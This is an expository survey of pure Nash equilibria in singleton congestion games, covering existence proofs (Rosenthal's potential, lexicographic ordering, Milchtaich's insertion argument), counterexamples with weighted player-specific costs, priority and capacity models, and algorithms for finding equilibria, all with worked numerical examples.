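# Pure Nash equilibria in singleton congestion games: existence, computation and cost

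## The game, its equilibria and its variants

A congestion game models people, firms or programs that compete for shared resources, such as roads, servers or suppliers. Each player picks from a common pool, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players have picked it, whoever they are. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that each has a stable outcome in which nobody randomises. His proof uses a single number that falls whenever a player makes an improving move. Some other games have no such outcome. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always wants to switch.

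In a singleton congestion game, every player uses exactly one resource. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2021) gives the example of ride-hailing drivers who each pick one area of a city and compete with the other drivers there. A commuter who picks a route made up of many roads plays a general congestion game instead. Computer scientists often call the singleton case a load balancing game because jobs that choose among machines fit it exactly. *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2022) uses this name.

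### The definition and a three-player example

A general congestion game has n players and m resources. Each player chooses one strategy from her own collection, and each strategy is a set of resources. The load n_r is the number of players whose chosen set contains resource r. Each resource r has a cost function c_r, where c_r(k) is the cost to each player on r when k players are on it. A player's total cost is the sum of c_r(n_r) over the resources in her chosen set. In a singleton congestion game, every strategy contains exactly one resource, so the total cost to a player on r is c_r(n_r).

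A pure Nash equilibrium is an assignment of players to resources in which no player can pay less by moving alone. Suppose a player sits on r and could also use s. If she stays, she pays c_r(n_r). If she moves, she adds herself to the load on s and pays c_s(n_s + 1). The assignment is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

c_r(n_r) ≤ c_s(n_s + 1)

for every player, where r is the resource she is on and s runs over every other resource she may use. A player who would pay the same either way stays put, since the inequality allows equality.

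A game with three players and three resources illustrates all of this. Player A may use resource 1 or 2, player B may use 2 or 3, and player C may use only 3. The cost of each resource equals its load, so c_r(k) = k. Only A and B have a choice, so there are four possible assignments. In the table, A1 means that A is on resource 1, and the last column gives the sum of the three players' costs.

| Assignment | Loads on 1, 2, 3 | A, B and C pay | Improving move | Total |
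|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B2, C3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | none | 3 |
| A2, B3, C3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | none | 5 |
| A1, B3, C3 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | B to resource 2, where she pays 1 | 5 |
| A2, B2, C3 | 0, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | A to resource 1, where she pays 1 | 5 |

Both rows are equilibria. C can use only resource 3, so only A and B could move. In the first row, A and B each have a cost of 1. A's cost would rise to 2 if she joined B on resource 2, and B's would rise to 2 if she joined C on resource 3. In the second row, A is alone on resource 2 with a cost of 1, and her cost would be the same on the empty resource 1. B shares resource 3 with C at a cost of 2, and her cost would still be 2 if she joined A on resource 2. B and C each have twice the cost they have in the first row.

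The bad equilibrium persists because A is indifferent. If she moved to resource 1, her own cost would not change, B could then move to resource 2, and everyone would have cost 1. But equilibrium only requires that no player can lower her own cost by moving while the others stay put, and A's move would not lower hers.

### Why the game is small to write down

The usual way to describe a game to a computer is a table with one entry for every combination of choices. With 20 players and 10 resources, that table has 10^20 entries. A singleton congestion game needs only its cost functions and each player's list of permitted resources. The cost functions fit in an m by n table with one row for each resource and one column for each possible load, which makes 200 numbers here. The lists take at most another 200 yes-or-no entries.

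*Fast and Compact* (Ieong, McGrew and colleagues, 2005) starts from this compact representation. General congestion games use the same small cost table, but they also need a list of strategies for every player, and a player who chooses among sets of resources may have up to 2^m − 1 strategies. For 50 resources that is more than 10^15. This difference matters for the algorithms discussed later because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. Trying every assignment counts as efficient if the input is a table of all assignments, but an efficient algorithm for a singleton game must run in time polynomial in n and m, which brute force does not.

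The description shrinks further when every player may use every resource. Such a game is symmetric, and since its players are interchangeable, stability depends only on the loads. Three players who may all use three resources have 27 assignments but only 10 load patterns. When players have personal lists, the loads alone no longer determine stability. In the second row of the running example's table, whether resource 3 is stable with its load of 2 depends on who is using it, because B has another resource to compare it with and C does not.

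### Pure and mixed equilibria

Research on these games usually focuses on pure equilibria because they always exist, and Zhou and colleagues regard them as a more natural choice than mixed equilibria in any game that has them. A mixed equilibrium, in which players choose their resource at random, is harder to defend as a description of behaviour. By contrast, Ieong and colleagues point out that even players of limited rationality, who simply take one improving move after another, end up in a pure equilibrium.

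The preference looks less secure when players choose simultaneously among identical resources without communicating. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (Lee, Abate and Wooldridge, 2025) studies this setting. Every player wants the emptiest resource but can't tell which one it will be, so the paper takes as its baseline the mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses each of the m resources with probability 1/m. With three players and three resources whose cost equals their load, each player's expected cost is 1 + 2/3, since each of the other two players chooses her resource with probability 1/3. The expected total cost is 5, compared with 3 in a pure equilibrium, where the players spread out. Which figure describes real behaviour depends on whether the players can coordinate, by talking or by repeatedly adjusting their choices, and the theory of pure equilibria mostly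 assumes that they can.

### Social cost and the two ratios

The last column of the table above is the social cost, the sum of all players' costs. Since each of the n_r players on resource r has cost c_r(n_r), the social cost equals the sum of n_r · c_r(n_r) over all resources. Some authors also consider the highest cost of any player, which is 1 in the good equilibrium of the example and 2 in the bad one. The two measures can rank assignments differently, and bounds for one do not apply to the other.

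The price of anarchy of a game is the cost of its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost a planner could achieve. In the example these costs are 5 and 3, so the ratio is 5/3. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the largest ratio of any game in the class. Both uses are current, for instance in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026), but theorems are nearly always about classes. One game with ratio 5/3 proves that the price of anarchy is at least 5/3 for any class containing it, while proving that no game in the class has a higher ratio requires a general argument. For linear costs, the price of anarchy is 5/2.

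The price of stability is defined like the price of anarchy, but with the best equilibrium instead of the worst. In the example the optimum is an equilibrium, so the ratio is 1. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, motivate it with a protocol designer who can propose an outcome but cannot force anyone to accept it, and who therefore wants the lowest-cost outcome from which no player will deviate. The price of anarchy suits situations where nobody proposes an outcome and the players may end up in any equilibrium.

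A game in the same paper shows how far apart the two ratios can be. It has n players and two resources with fixed costs 1 and n, and the players who use a resource split its cost equally. If all players use the resource that costs n, each pays 1. A player who moved to the other resource would pay its full cost of 1 alone, so no one gains by moving and this is an equilibrium. The players pay n in total when they could have paid 1, so the price of anarchy is n. It is also an equilibrium for all players to use the cheaper resource, so the price of stability is 1.

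A second game of theirs, drawn as a network but in effect a singleton game, shows that even the best equilibrium can be wasteful. Three players can share a resource of price 1.01, and each also has a private alternative, at prices 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If all three share, each pays about 0.337, so the third player switches to her private resource at 0.333. The other two then pay 0.505 each, so the second switches to hers at 0.5. The first would now pay the full 1.01 alone, so she switches to hers at 1. This is the game's only equilibrium, and the players pay about 1.83 in total, compared with 1.01 if they all shared. With k players, the ratio of these two totals approaches 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k as the price of the shared resource falls towards 1, and this sum grows like the logarithm of k.

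In both of these games, a resource's cost to each player falls as more players choose it. Most of the literature on singleton games assumes the opposite, so results for one setting may not hold in the other.

### One name, several classes

Theorems about "singleton congestion games" sometimes seem to contradict each other, usually because they concern different games. Ieong and colleagues let every player use every resource and put no condition on the costs. Their motivating example is factories choosing among suppliers, where a supplier may have economies of scale at one level of output and be overloaded at another. Without conditions on the costs, a game can have many equilibria. For example, if every resource costs nothing at an even load and a prohibitive amount at an odd one, any split of the players into even groups is an equilibrium. With 20 players and 10 resources, there are 92,378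 such load patterns.

In their work on selfish load balancing, Suri, Tóth and Zhou give each player a list of permitted resources and assume that costs rise with the load. Zhou and colleagues (a different Zhou) also give each player such a list but allow any non-decreasing costs. Lee and colleagues reserve the name for games with identical resources and an increasing, convex cost. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, lets every player use every resource but gives each player her own cost function for each one, so two players on the same resource can have different costs. He calls these "congestion games", and he calls a game symmetric when the players share their payoff functions, which differs from the use of "symmetric" above.

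*Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) divides the field by whether all players may use the same resources and whether costs are monotone in the load. Games also differ in whether all players have the same cost functions and whether they all have the same weight. When players are weighted, the load on a resource is the total weight of the players using it. A lorry, for example, takes up more road than a motorcycle.

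| Class | Who may use what | Costs | Treated by | Pure equilibrium always? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted (the default here) | personal lists | common, non-decreasing | Zhou and colleagues; with rising costs, Suri, Tóth and Zhou | yes |
| Symmetric, arbitrary costs | everyone, everything | common, any shape | Ieong and colleagues | yes |
| Identical resources | everyone, everything | one increasing convex function | Lee and colleagues | yes |
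| Player-specific | everyone, everything | personal, non-decreasing | Milchtaich | yes |
| Weighted | personal lists | common, non-decreasing in total weight | Bilò and Vinci | yes |
| Weighted and player-specific | everyone, everything | personal, non-decreasing in total weight | Milchtaich | no |

Unless stated otherwise, the rest of this report assumes that all players face the same cost functions, that these functions never decrease as the load grows, and that each player may have her own list of allowed resources. Symmetric games are the special case in which every list contains every resource. Milchtaich's class contains this default class even though it gives every player access to every resource, because a player will never choose a resource if her personal cost there is set high enough.

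Small changes to the running example illustrate the last three rows of the table. Suppose first that A's cost on resource 1 is twice its load and everything else is unchanged. The two original equilibria remain. The assignment A2, B2, C3, which A used to leave for resource 1, is now an equilibrium too, because her cost is 2 where she is and would also be 2 on resource 1. Suppose instead that A has her original costs but weight 2. In the assignment A1, B2, C3, she puts a load of 2 on resource 1, so her cost is 2. Bilò and Vinci multiply each player's cost by her weight when computing the social cost, which gives 2 · 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 here, whereas a plain sum would give 4. Ratios for weighted games depend on which definition is used.

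A general congestion game may have no pure equilibrium if players have different weights or different cost functions, but a singleton game with only one of these differences always has one. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking show in *Pure Nash equilibria in player-specific and weighted congestion games* that this guarantee holds as long as each player's strategies form the bases of a matroid, a family of equal-sized sets with a rule for exchanging one element at a time. Single resources are the simplest example. Takazawa (2024) extends this result in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond*. Milchtaich shows that when players differ in both weight and cost functions, and have three or more resources to choose from, even a singleton game may have no pure equilibrium.

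## Proofs that an equilibrium exists

Every guarantee of a pure equilibrium in the table above is proved in one of three ways. The three proofs need different assumptions about the costs and the players, which explains the single "no" in the table.

### Rosenthal's potential

The oldest proof comes from Rosenthal's *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (1973). It attaches one number to each assignment of players. For each resource, add up its costs at every load from 1 to the current load, and then add the results for all resources:

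Φ = sum over all resources r of [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)]

This number is the potential Φ, and an empty resource adds nothing to it. If players arrived one at a time and each player's cost were fixed at the load just after she arrived, Φ would be the sum of those costs.

Suppose one player moves from r to s. The sum for r loses its last term, c_r(n_r), which is what she paid before. The sum for s gains the term c_s(n_s + 1), which is what she pays now. Her move may also change what other players on r and s pay, but it changes no other term of Φ. The potential therefore changes by

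c_s(n_s + 1) − c_r(n_r),

which is exactly the change in the mover's own cost.

A game has finitely many assignments, so at least one has the lowest potential Φ. That assignment is an equilibrium, because any move that benefited the player making it would lower Φ below its minimum. The same equation shows that improving moves cannot go on forever. Each one lowers Φ, so the players never return to an earlier assignment, and they stop only when no improving move remains.

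The proof does not depend on how c_r(k) compares with c_r(k + 1), so costs may rise, fall or vary irregularly as the load grows. It also does not need singleton strategies, because a move in a general congestion game swaps several last terms at once instead of one. Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad (2011), in *A formula for Nash equilibria in monotone singleton congestion games*, credit Monderer and Shapley with the converse, that every game with a potential of this exact kind is a congestion game in another form.

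In the running example each cost equals the load, so a resource with two players contributes 1 + 2 = 3 to the potential. The good equilibrium A1, B2, C3 has potential 3, and the other three assignments all have potential 4. The bad equilibrium A2, B3, C3 is a local minimum but not a global one. If only A moves to resource 1, or only B moves to resource 2, the potential stays at 4, but if both move it falls to 3. Minimising the potential therefore finds an equilibrium, but not all of them.

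An equilibrium can fail to minimise the potential Φ because players have different lists of allowed resources. Sbabou and colleagues report that in symmetric games with non-decreasing costs, every equilibrium minimises Φ. Moving from an equilibrium to any other load pattern removes some terms from Φ and adds equally many. A term removed from resource r is at most c_r(n_r), and a term added to resource s is at least c_s(n_s + 1). In an equilibrium of a symmetric game, c_r(n_r) never exceeds c_s(n_s + 1), so the potential cannot fall. In the bad equilibrium of the running example, however, resource 3 costs 2 while the empty resource 1 would cost 1. This difference persists because neither B nor C may use resource 1.

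The potential can fall while the social cost rises, as it does in the earlier network game with a shared resource of price 1.01. When all three players share the resource, the potential is 1.01 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 1.852. As the players leave one after another, it falls to 1.848, 1.843 and 1.833, each time by exactly what the leaver saves. Meanwhile the social cost, which is the players' total payment, rises from 1.01 to 1.83.

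### Ordering assignments by who pays most

Another proof requires costs that never fall as the load grows, but it covers some games that Rosenthal's formula does not. It uses a list of the players' costs, from highest to lowest. Of two such lists, the lower is the one with the smaller entry at the first place where they differ, whatever comes after. For example, (5, 3, 3) is lower than (5, 4, 1). This is lexicographic order, which dictionaries use for words.

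Now suppose a player with cost p on resource r moves to resource s, where her cost is q < p. The players who remain on r had cost p before the move and have cost at most p after it. The players already on s had cost at most q and now have cost q, so they stay below p. Everyone else's cost is unchanged. Hence no cost above p has changed, no player's cost has risen to p or higher, and at least one fewer player has cost exactly p. The first difference between the two lists is therefore at an entry that was p and is now smaller, so the new list is lower.

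Since every improving move lowers the list and there are only finitely many assignments, the moves must end. An assignment with the lowest list is an equilibrium. It also has the lowest possible maximum cost, because the first entry in the list is the maximum cost.

The order compares the highest costs first and uses lower ones only to break ties, so the list can fall even when the social cost rises. Suppose one player is alone on r at a cost of 5, three others are on s at a cost of 1 each, and a fourth player on s would raise the cost there to 4 each. The player on r gains by moving to s. The move quadruples the other three players' costs and doubles the social cost from 8 to 16, but the list falls from (5, 1, 1, 1) to (4, 4, 4, 4).

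Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009), in *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*, show how to turn the list into a single number by raising each cost to a large enough power and adding the results. In the example just given, the sixth power is too small, since the sum would rise from 15,628 to 16,384. With the seventh power it falls from 78,128 to 65,536. When the power is large enough, the sum falls with every improving move, but unlike Rosenthal's number, it does not fall by the amount the mover gains.

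The proof fails if a resource's cost can fall as its load increases. In the same network game, the first player to leave the shared resource slightly lowers her own cost but raises the costs of the two who stay, so the list of costs rises from (0.337, 0.337, 0.337) to (0.505, 0.505, 0.333).

In general, the list must also contain the costs of players rather than of resources. Harks and colleagues give an example with two players on a resource that always costs 10 and an empty resource whose cost equals its load. If one player moves to the empty resource, the players' costs go down from (10, 10) to (10, 1), but the resources' costs go up from (10, 0) to (10, 1). When costs strictly increase with the load, either list works. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and colleagues could therefore order the delays of links instead of the costs of players in *The Structure and Complexity of Nash Equilibria for a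 Selfish Routing Game*. They credit this early version of the argument to Kurt Mehlhorn.

Harks and colleagues extend the proof to groups of players. The list falls whenever several players move at once and each of them gains, so some assignment, called a strong equilibrium, is stable against every such joint move. If all players have the same weight, every pure equilibrium of a singleton game with non-decreasing costs is strong, a result that Harks and colleagues attribute to Holzman and Law-Yone.

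No group of players can leave an equilibrium in a way that makes every member better off. Suppose a group did. Any member who moves must end up on a resource whose load is no higher than before, since otherwise she could already have gained by moving there alone. So no load rises, and because the number of players stays the same, no load falls either. The members have therefore only exchanged places, which leaves the sum of their costs unchanged, so they cannot all have gained.

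Even the bad equilibrium of the running example is strong in this sense. If A moves to resource 1 and B to resource 2, B gains but A neither gains nor loses. Harks and colleagues also discuss the stricter super strong equilibrium, which rules out joint moves that help at least one member and hurt none. The bad equilibrium is not super strong, because this joint move helps B without hurting A.

### Players with different weights

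The ordering proof works unchanged for weighted players, whose costs c_r(W) depend on the total weight W on the resource. All players on a resource still have the same cost. So when a player of any weight moves from r to s, those already on s end up with the mover's new cost, which is less than p, and the cost to those still on r does not increase.

Harks and colleagues make an even weaker assumption. They let the cost of a resource depend on exactly which players use it, provided that the cost never rises when some of them leave. In one of their examples, wireless terminals each connect to a base station, and the cost of a station is the total interference between all pairs of terminals connected to it.

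Rosenthal's sum has no such natural extension, because its value would depend on the order in which one counts the players. For example, if two players of weights 1 and 2 are both on a resource r with c_r(W) = W², counting the lighter player first gives 1 + 9 = 10, and counting the heavier one first gives 4 + 9 = 13.

This game has no exact potential. Suppose both players start on the free resource. The lighter player moves to r, which raises her cost by 1, and the heavier player follows, which raises hers by 9. The lighter player then moves back, which lowers her cost by 9, and the heavier player does the same, which lowers hers by 4. Both players are back where they started, but the changes in the movers' costs add up to −3. An exact potential would change by the same amount as the mover's cost at each step, so it would end 3 lower than it began. This is impossible, because a potential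 depends only on which resource each player is using.

For linear costs, multiplying each change by the mover's weight fixes the problem. With c_r(W) = W, the weighted changes over the same four moves sum to 1 + 6 − 3 − 4 = 0. This fails for c_r(W) = W², where the sum is 1 + 18 − 9 − 8 = 2. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) cites a general theorem that if every weighted congestion game with costs from some class has a potential, the class contains only affine functions, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the load.

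*ρ/(1−ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes* (2022) also lists exponential costs, which is consistent with the stricter statement because it uses a looser definition of "potential". If every resource costs e^W, take the sum of e^W over all resources. When a player of weight w moves, this sum changes by (1 − e^(−w)) times the change in the cost of the resource she uses. The sum therefore falls whenever her cost falls, but the factor differs from her weight. With costs that are neither affine nor exponential, a general congestion game with weighted players may have no potential at all, but the ordering proof still shows that singleton games have equilibria.

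### Adding players one at a time

Both proofs fail when each player has her own cost functions. Two players on the same resource may then have different costs, so a move that slightly lowers the mover's cost can raise the cost of another player on her new resource far above p. Some of these games also have no potential, because a sequence of improving moves can return to its starting point.

Milchtaich proves existence by building up the equilibrium one player at a time. The proof requires that each player's cost on a resource never falls as the load grows, and that all players have the same weight. According to Sbabou and colleagues, Quint and Shubik, and separately Konishi, Le Breton and Weber, studied the same model independently.

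Suppose the first n − 1 players are in equilibrium. The last player arrives and picks the resource with the lowest cost for her. That resource now has one more player than before, and the other loads are unchanged. Only the players on that resource can have a reason to move, because everyone else's cost is unchanged and none of their alternatives has a lower cost than before.

If nobody on the fuller resource wants to leave, all n players are in equilibrium. Otherwise, a player who wants to leave moves to the resource that now has the lowest cost for her. The resource she left returns to its old load, and the one she joined is now one above its old load, so another player there may want to leave.

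This chain ends because no player moves twice. When a player picks resource s, she compares the costs of all resources at one above their old loads and finds that s has the lowest. From then on, the load on s is either what it was when she arrived or one lower, so her cost never exceeds its level on arrival. The loads on the other resources never drop below their old levels, so the cost of joining one never falls below the cost she used in her comparison. She therefore has no reason to leave s, and the same holds for the newcomer.

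When the chain stops, no player wants to move. This is clear for players who have already moved. If a player who has not moved is on the resource with the extra player, she does not want to leave, since otherwise the chain would have continued. If she is on any other resource, its load is the same as in the earlier equilibrium and no other resource has a lower load than it had then, so she still has no reason to move.

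A variant of the running example produces a full chain. Let A's cost on resource 1 be 1.5 times the load, let B's cost on resource 2 be 0.75 times the load, and let all other costs equal the load. A arrives first and picks resource 2, where her cost is 1 instead of 1.5. B picks resource 3 at a cost of 1, since joining A would cost her 1.5. C must use resource 3, which raises B's cost to 2. B moves to resource 2, where her cost is 1.5, and this raises A's cost to 2. A moves to resource 1, where her cost is 1.5. The chain ends at A1, B2, C3.

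When the last player arrives, she makes her choice and the others make at most n − 1 moves, for a total of at most n steps. Adding all the players one at a time therefore takes at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps, so the proof also gives a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium. The three players above needed five of the possible six steps.

*The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) applies this result to games in which players distribute forces over several battlefields, whose values may differ from player to player. If every player has only one unit to place, her best choices are the same as in a singleton game with personal payoffs, so a pure equilibrium exists and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

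### Weights and personal costs together

When players have different weights, the insertion proof fails because the load on a resource may not return to its old level after a newcomer drives a player away. If a newcomer of weight 3 displaces a player of weight 1, for example, the load stays 2 above its old level. The ordering proof doesn't apply either, because it requires all players on a resource to have the same cost. Milchtaich's counterexample, with three players and three resources, shows that an equilibrium may not exist.

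Players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3. Milchtaich states the game in payoffs, so players want high numbers, and subtracting every payoff from a constant would turn them into costs. Let W be the total weight on a resource, including the player's own. On resource 3, every player receives 1/W. Each player also has one alternative:

- Player 1 can use resource 2, where she receives 1/4 + 1/(15W).
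- Player 2 can use resource 2, where she receives 1/W − 3/20.
- Player 3 can use resource 1, where she receives 2/(3W).

Each player's remaining resource gives her −10, so she never picks it. All payoffs fall as the weight on the resource grows, as the model requires. The table gives the resulting choices. "At least" and "at most" cover both possible positions of the player not mentioned in the second column.

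| Player | Position of another player | Payoff on resource 3 | Payoff on her alternative | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 3 is on resource 3 | at most 0.25 | at least 0.27 | resource 2 |
| 1 | Player 3 is on resource 1 | at least 0.33 | at most 0.32 | resource 3 |
| 2 | Player 1 is on resource 2 | at least 0.20 | 0.18 | resource 3 |
| 2 | Player 1 is on resource 3 | at most 0.33 | 0.35 | resource 2 |
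| 3 | Player 2 is on resource 2 | at least 0.25 | 0.22 | resource 3 |
| 3 | Player 2 is on resource 3 | at most 0.20 | 0.22 | resource 1 |

Suppose there is an equilibrium with player 3 on resource 3. Then player 1 must be on resource 2, so player 2 must be on resource 3, and so player 3 must be on resource 1, a contradiction. If player 3 is instead on resource 1, then player 1 must be on resource 3, player 2 on resource 2, and player 3 on resource 3, which is also a contradiction. So there is no pure equilibrium. Some of the payoffs are close (0.33 and 0.32, for example), but the argument depends only on the inequalities between them, so it still holds if the payoffs change slightly.

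A game of this kind with no equilibrium needs at least three players and three resources, because Milchtaich shows that an equilibrium always exists with only two players or only two resources. For two resources, suppose improving moves could form a cycle, and consider the point when the load on resource 2 is highest, just after some player has moved there. Resource 2 is never more crowded than this and resource 1 is never less crowded, so that player never gains by moving back, and the moves cannot form a cycle.

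In the paper on complementarities, Takazawa reports that Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that the matroid property is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption on the players' strategies that guarantees a pure equilibrium for weighted players.

### Priorities and capacities

So far, a resource has treated all its users alike, though players could have different cost functions. In practice, a server may run urgent jobs first, and a hospital with limited intern posts prefers some applicants to others. Ackermann, Goldberg and colleagues (2008), in *A Unified Approach to Congestion Games and Two-Sided Markets*, let each resource rank the players, with ties allowed. A resource serves only the highest-ranked of its users, and their cost depends on how many of them there are. Its other users have infinite cost.

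If all resources use the same ranking, existence follows from the ordinary case. Lower classes don't affect players in the top class, who therefore play a singleton game among themselves and reach an equilibrium. With their choices fixed, the next class does the same on the resources that remain open to it, and so on down the ranking.

When resources rank players differently, the proof needs a new argument because an improving move can make the list of players' costs rise. Suppose two low-priority players share a resource whose cost equals the number of players it serves, so each has cost 2. A high-priority player, who is alone on another resource with cost 3, joins them. Her cost falls to 1, and the other two players' costs become infinite. Ackermann and colleagues therefore order their list from the lowest cost upwards. A resource that serves k players contributes the entries c_r(1), …,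 c_r(k), each paired with the priority of the players it serves, and an infinite entry for each player it turns away. If two entries have equal cost, the one with the higher priority counts as lower.

In the example, the list has fallen because its first entry changed from a cost of 1 at low priority to a cost of 1 at high priority. Ackermann and colleagues prove that every improving move lowers this list if costs are common to all players. For personal costs, they prove existence with an algorithm. Two older theorems are special cases of that result. If all players have equal priority everywhere, the game is Milchtaich's. If no two players have equal priority at any resource, each resource serves at most one player, and the equilibria are the stable matchings that Gale and Shapley studied in 1962. In these matchings, any resource that a player would prefer to her own already serves someone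 with higher priority there.

An infinite cost is a harsh penalty for low priority, and Ackermann and colleagues left open how to model a finite one. Takazawa (2024), in *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities*, answers this with a cost d_r(x, y) that depends on two numbers. The first, x, counts the players on the resource who rank above the player in question, and y counts those of her own rank, including herself. The cost must not fall when either number grows. It must also satisfy

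d_r(x, y) ≤ d_r(x + y − 1, 1),

which means that a player never pays more for sharing with equals than she would if those equals all outranked her. Ackermann's model is the case in which d_r is infinite as soon as x is at least 1. Bilò and Vinci had earlier studied a queue in which chance breaks the ties, so that a player's expected place is x + (y + 1)/2 and her cost is an affine function of that place. This also fits the condition.

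In the running example, suppose that A ranks above B and B above C at every resource, and that each player's cost is her place in the queue. The assignment A2, B3, C3 is still an equilibrium, but B's cost falls from 2 to 1, and only C's cost is raised by sharing resource 3.

Takazawa proves that singleton games in this model always have a pure equilibrium, even if the resources rank the players differently and the players have personal costs. With common costs, a list of cost and priority pairs again decreases with each improving move. With personal costs and different rankings, the proof gives a finite procedure but no polynomial bound on its length, whereas O(n³m) changes of strategy suffice in Ackermann's version with infinite penalties. Much like the players in Milchtaich's counterexample, these players differ both in their costs and in how much they affect one another, but here an equilibrium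 always exists. Whether unequal influence can rule out an equilibrium therefore depends on the form it takes, even when players have personal costs.

If all resources use the same ranking and all players have the same cost functions, Takazawa's result extends to players who choose arbitrary sets of resources. The proof again handles the classes one at a time. Within a class, Rosenthal's sum is again a potential function, with c_r(k) replaced by d_r(x, k), where x is fixed by the classes above.

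In *Congestion Games with Capacitated Resources*, Gourvès, Monnot and colleagues give each resource a capacity and a strict order of the players. If more players choose a resource than it can hold, it accepts those who come first in its order, and the rest have infinite cost. All accepted players have the same cost, which depends on their number. Singleton games with capacities always have a pure equilibrium, and improving moves always lead to one, even if costs are not monotone. The proof again compares costs from the lowest upwards and uses the order of the players to break ties.

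When resources have capacities, an equilibrium may not exist if players can choose bundles of resources. Gourvès and colleagues give an example with two players, who each choose either resource x alone or resources y and z together. Player 1 comes first in every order. Resource x holds one player and costs 2. Resource z holds one player and is free. Resource y holds both players, and costs 3 if one player uses it and nothing if both do.

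If both choose x, player 2 has no place and switches to the bundle, where she pays 3. Player 1 then prefers the bundle as well, because with two users y is free and she has first claim on z. This leaves player 2 without a place on z, so she goes to x. Now player 1 is alone on the bundle and pays 3, so she returns to x, and both players are on x again. These are the only four assignments, so the game has no pure equilibrium. With only two resources, an equilibrium always exists. In general, Gourvès and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game with capacities and bundles has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even for two players with the same strategies. An efficient test would therefore yield efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known efficient algorithm.

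## Finding an equilibrium as a scheduling problem

Milchtaich's insertion proof gives a fast way to find an equilibrium. A second method, from scheduling theory, describes all the equilibria of a symmetric game and finds one with the lowest potential in a restricted game. It requires common costs that never fall as the load grows.

We can treat each player as a job of unit length, each resource as a machine, and c_r(k) as the time at which machine r has finished k jobs. A machine releases all its jobs together, so each of the n_r players on r waits until c_r(n_r). The costs must be nondecreasing in k because a machine cannot finish k + 1 jobs before it has finished k.

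### One threshold for symmetric games

Suppose every player may use every resource, and let cap_r(t) be the largest load, from 0 to n, at which resource r costs at most t. Then all n players can be placed so that each has cost at most t exactly when the sum of cap_r(t) over all resources is at least n.

Let t be the smallest amount that passes this threshold test. Then t is one of the nm entries in the cost table, because the capacities change only at those values. Let low_r be the largest load at which r costs strictly less than t, or 0 if there is none. The numbers low_r sum to less than n, since otherwise a smaller amount would have passed the test.

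The equilibria are exactly the load vectors that sum to n and satisfy

low_r ≤ n_r ≤ cap_r(t)

on every resource r.

Such a vector is an equilibrium because no player gains by moving. Each player's cost is at most t, because the load on her resource is within its capacity. If she moved to another resource s, the load there would be at least low_s + 1, so her cost would be at least t.

For the converse, suppose that in some equilibrium a resource r is above its capacity, so each of its users has a cost above t. The capacities sum to at least n, so some other resource s is below its capacity. A player who moved from r to s would have a cost of at most t, which contradicts equilibrium. Suppose instead that some resource s has a load below low_s. The numbers low_r sum to less than n, so some other resource r has a load above low_r, and each of its users has a cost of at least t. One of them could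 move to s and have a cost below t, which is again a contradiction.

Take four players and three resources with costs x, 2x and 3x at load x. The table shows the capacities at two thresholds.

| Resource | Cost at loads 1, 2, 3, 4 | Capacity at t = 2 | Capacity at t = 3 | Largest load costing less than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
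| Sum | | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Only three players fit at t = 2, so the threshold is 3. Resource 1 must have two or three users, resource 2 must have one, and resource 3 may have one or none. The equilibrium loads are (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1). Because the players are interchangeable, these loads correspond to 4 and 12 of the 81 possible assignments, respectively.

The highest cost is 3 in both equilibria, but the social cost is 11 in (3, 1, 0) and 9 in (2, 1, 1). The fourth player's cost is 3 whether she joins resource 1 or resource 3, but joining resource 1 also raises the cost of each of the two players already there from 2 to 3.

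Sbabou and colleagues state the formula in terms of slots. The slot (r, k) is the k-th place on resource r, and its cost is c_r(k). In an equilibrium, the players occupy the n slots with the lowest costs, filling the lower slots on each resource before the higher ones. If no two slots have the same cost, there is only one equilibrium load vector. In the example above, three slots cost less than 3 and two cost 3, so there are two ways to choose the fourth slot.

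Ties do not always multiply the equilibria this much. In one of the paper's examples, with eight players and four resources, seven slots are better than all others and five tie for eighth place. Two of the five lie directly above another tied slot on the same resource and cannot be filled before it, which leaves three equilibria.

The equilibria depend only on the order of the costs. If the costs in the four-player example were squared, t would be 9 instead of 3, but the equilibria would be the same.

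Finding one equilibrium takes little computation. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, let the players enter one at a time, each choosing the resource with the lowest cost to her at that point. No player later wants to switch. If a later player joins her resource, that player has just found its cost to be no higher than that of any alternative, and both have the same alternatives. If a later player chooses another resource, switching to that resource can only become less attractive. Each of the n players compares m resources, so the procedure takes O(nm) steps.

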